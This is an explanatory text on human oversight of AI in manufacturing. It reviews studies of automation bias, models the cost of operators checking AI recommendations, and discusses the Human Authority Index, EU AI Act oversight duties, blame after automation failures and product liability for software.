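In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, formed four groups of 23. The first group had an ordinary alarm system. The second had one that filtered out less important alarms. The third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected a fault early, explained its possible consequences and listed the steps to recover. The analysis covers 87 of the participants.

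Each person dealt with three faults. In the two simpler ones, which affected the pressure in a methanol tank, the group with AI reacted and recovered faster than the third group, set off fewer alarms and performed better overall. In the third fault, a cooling failure threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The AI made hardly any measurable difference there, except that people acknowledged more alarms.

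The filtered alarms were the only aid that measurably reduced errors in the alarm flood. This result might be chance, since the researchers ran dozens of statistical tests, but it is still a useful caution for a plant that wants to buy an AI assistant before tidying up its alarms. AI made no measurable difference to the error rate in any of the three scenarios, although groups of about 21 people can reveal only a large effect.

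All three faults were in the plant's equipment, not in the AI's advice. They show how much faster people can work with useful advice, but not what they do when the advice is wrong.

### When the advice is wrong

The best figures on how wrong AI advice affects people's decisions come from medicine and laboratory tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell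 from 82.3% to 45.5%.

People may also keep repeating an AI's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, students classified samples of cells by colour, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. Students without AI got 4% of those samples wrong. Students with AI got 35% wrong, or 32% if they had been warned that the AI could err. In the second phase, students who had used AI without a warning got 24% of the same type of sample wrong, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had AI. The warning therefore did more to stop students from repeating the mistake later than to stop them from following the wrong advice initially.

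Other results are much milder. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays first alone and then with an AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both cases. Answering first may have protected them, though the studies differ in other ways too. On these figures, feedback would improve accuracy on average if it were right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. Automation bias is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on people to catch wrong advice than against giving them advice.

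None of these experiments took place in a factory. The Siemens inspectors coped better with an AI's errors, but they had a faultless board for comparison, and radiologists have no equivalent reference for a patient. So the pump plant's operators will probably be better at checking a visible pore than a recommended cutting speed.

### Sixty recommendations an hour

Suppose new software recommends machine settings across the whole line, and the operator has to approve each one. It sends him 60 recommendations an hour. A proper check takes three minutes, because he has to look at the tool, the material and the last few measurements. Checking one hour's recommendations properly would therefore take three hours. He can keep up only by spending a minute or less on each, so his approval becomes a formality.

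To compare the remedies, suppose 3 of the 60 recommendations are wrong. Two are small changes that would cost €10 each, and the third is a large one that would cost €130. A proper check catches 80% of errors, and a one-minute glance catches 20%. The operator's time costs €36 an hour.

| Arrangement | Checking time per hour | Cost of time | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | None | €0 | €150 | €150 |
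| One operator glances at all 60 | 60 min | €36 | €120 | €156 |
| Three operators check all 60 | 180 min | €108 | €30 | €138 |
| One operator checks a random 20 | 60 min | €36 | €110 | €146 |
| He checks the 15 that the software is least sure of | 45 min | €27 | €70 | €97 |
| He checks the 12 that exceed fixed limits | 36 min | €22 | €46 | €68 |

The row for the 15 least certain recommendations is based on the assumption that they account for two thirds of the losses. In the last row, the software is allowed to make small changes by itself, and all large changes, including the €130 mistake, go to the operator.

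Requiring an operator to formally approve every decision gives a worse result than requiring no approval, because it takes up the operator's time and catches few errors. Bainbridge cites a study with a similar outcome, in which performance fell with a computer's help because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

Adding staff would catch the most errors, but two extra operators cost €72 an hour. That would be worth paying if one mistake could injure somebody or ruin a large order. In this example the extra operators save little, and the plant might cut their posts after a few quiet months.

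The threshold based on the software's own confidence estimate is easy to set up, but it fails when the software is wrong and the estimate is high. Fixed limits on the size of a change don't depend on that estimate, but they let small changes add up. Ten changes of 1% in the same direction amount to about 10%, and none would reach the operator. The limits should therefore also cover the total change since a person last checked. A person still has to choose the limits, and that choice becomes the most important decision in the arrangement.

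Random sampling catches few errors but is a good way to estimate how often they occur. If the operator checked two random recommendations an hour, he would spend six minutes an hour on checks and examine 320 recommendations in four 40-hour weeks. He would find about 13 errors at the current rate and about 26 if the rate had doubled. The plant could combine this with fixed limits for €3.60 an hour. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy the operator's trust in it, so if the plant also mixes in deliberately wrong recommendations, it should tell him beforehand and reveal each one straight afterwards.

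Better screens could improve each check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which an AI was unsure. Showing them the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, improved their accuracy when the AI was right (79.3% correct, compared with 71.3% without it) and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). No other kind of help tested did both. The operator's screen could similarly show the tool's wear and the last ten measurements before it shows the recommended speed.

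Hiding the AI's answers may reduce over-reliance, but it can also make people less accurate when the AI is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, with no significant gain on those it had got wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the AI's answers, showed less sign of over-reliance. But on the questions the AI had got right, they scored 25.1 points below those who saw its two answers, and so below people with no help.

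### The Human Authority Index

A plant would find it useful to know which of the five conditions is missing before something goes wrong. Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, proposes a "Human Authority Index" for this purpose. It treats authority as something that the technology, the organisation and the people produce together, and it has three dimensions:

- Decision clarity is whether people know who decides what, how the system reached its current state, and when to override it or escalate.
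- Cognitive sustainability is whether they can keep up with the demands on their attention over a shift and keep their skills over a career.
- Psychosocial safety is whether they feel that they have real influence, that their expertise counts, and that they can raise concerns without blame.

Chirgwin illustrates the index with an invented control centre for driverless trucks at an open-pit mine. In the bad version, each operator watches more than 20 trucks for 12 hours. Trucks stop or change route without explanation, many alarms are false, and operators are unsure when to step in. They describe themselves as babysitters and rarely report near misses because they expect blame. In the good version, the screen shows why a truck stopped and whether the operator may observe, intervene or escalate. The centre has cut its alarm categories from 11 to 4. Operators rotate between tasks and practise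 manual control on a simulator, and managers have promised not to blame anyone for intervening in good faith.

In the good version of the story, near-miss reports rise by 34%, a figure that is illustrative rather than measured. Chirgwin states that the index "remains a conceptual model" derived from theory and practical experience, and that researchers still have to test whether its scores predict safety.

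An appendix turns the index into a questionnaire with a fourth dimension, work design, and a total of 100 points. Practised skill and the allocation of tasks and authority get 10 points each, and the ability to override the system gets 8. A plant whose operators couldn't override anything could therefore, in principle, still score 92. Strength in one of the five conditions of oversight doesn't make up for weakness in another, so a plant that used the questionnaire should set a minimum for each item and treat the total as secondary.

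The questionnaire also asks whether monitoring of workers is reasonable and transparent. Chirgwin links this question to a 2026 law in New South Wales that requires businesses to assess whether software that allocates work causes excessive workloads, surveillance or discrimination.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns several of the conditions into legal duties. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

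- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

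These duties cover information, understanding, skill and the power to act. They give less assurance of enough time, because neither article sets a minimum per decision. An operator with 60 approvals an hour would have a good case that he can't oversee the system "effectively", but a court would have to agree. The duty to stay aware of automation bias also gives limited protection. In the experiment with cell samples, a warning hardly reduced the errors people made when the advice was wrong.

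Much factory software falls outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI for hiring, promotion and dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating workers, and for allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. The pump plant's scheduling agent would probably count as high-risk if it gave the hardest jobs to the workers with the best records. It wouldn't if it only put orders in sequence, and neither would the vision model that rejects housings.

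These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety law. The later date is also the deadline for the Machinery Regulation's matching requirements, which will cover the cobot's people-detection model.

Oversight of this kind protects workers only indirectly. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises the usual focus on the person who operates the AI, because the AI can distort that person's judgement even when they keep formal authority. The paper focuses instead on whether the people subject to the decision can still understand it, question it and help to reshape it. The worker at the hottest station still needs a way to object, even if the line leader reviews the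 agent's task assignments carefully. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system seriously affects them.

### Matching responsibility to authority

In 2012, Frank Flemisch and colleagues, who were working on highly automated cars, set out how responsibility should relate to authority, ability and control. Authority is what someone is allowed to do, ability is what they can do, and control is what they do to steer the result. They argued that the four should be consistent, so nobody should have authority beyond their ability, or responsibility beyond their authority and ability.

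The operator who receives 60 recommendations an hour has the authority to refuse any of them but can check only 20. If the plant holds him responsible for all 60, it breaks the principle. People can also have less responsibility than their influence warrants. For example, a supplier who changes the scheduling agent's award rule in an update greatly affects which orders are late but might not be held responsible for any of the delays.

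Applied strictly, the principle could leave nobody responsible. The operator couldn't have checked the fatal setting, the supplier couldn't have foreseen the new material, and the software can't bear responsibility. But whoever decided that one operator would approve 60 recommendations an hour had the authority to decide otherwise, and could have calculated that the operator wouldn't have time to check them all. The people who organise a plant can be responsible for how it is organised, even if they had no part in the individual decision.

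In practice, when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the nearest person, even if they had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, and developed it in a 2019 article whose cases include Three Mile Island. The term compares the person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the system's reputation and its makers.

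In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself with one employee on board to monitor it. Its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the employee with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

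Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip, and a colleague who watched the road might well have stopped in time. But Uber had given her the task that Bainbridge describes, watching for hours for a rare failure, and had removed the second person who might have kept her alert. It was fair to hold her partly responsible, but much harder to justify charging only her.

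In the pump plant, the log could have the same effect. It records the operator's name beside every approved setting, so after an accident it would appear to show that he had made the decision. The plant could also record how many other recommendations were waiting, how long he had for each and what was on his screen, so that investigators could judge him by what he was able to do. This wouldn't excuse carelessness, because the same record would count against him if he had five minutes, a clear warning and nothing else to do.

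### Software as a product

Compensation can be easier to settle than blame. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

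The Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a machine or in the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if it results from an update under the manufacturer's control or the lack of a necessary safety update. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of any ability it has to keep learning. If the pump plant substantially modified a safety model outside the manufacturer's control, the plant could become liable as a manufacturer.

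An injured operator could hardly find the defect in a neural network without help. Courts can therefore order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. In Germany, the operator's accident insurer would normally pay first and could then claim against the manufacturer.

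The rules partly counteract the moral crumple zone. Suppose a defective people-detection model lets the cobot strike a worker, and a colleague supervising the cobot failed to press the stop. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured worker by blaming the colleague. But if the supervisor was the one injured, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of his own fault. It would then matter a great deal whether he had the time and information to prevent the accident, and a log that showed only his approvals would hurt his case.

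The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover the plant's lost production, or damage to property that the owner uses only for business. If the software recommends a setting that breaks a €5,000 tool without hurting anyone, the contract and national law determine whether the supplier pays. A supplier will probably want the contract to say that the customer's staff must verify every recommendation. Before signing, the plant's management should ask how many recommendations staff would have to check each hour, and how long each check takes.
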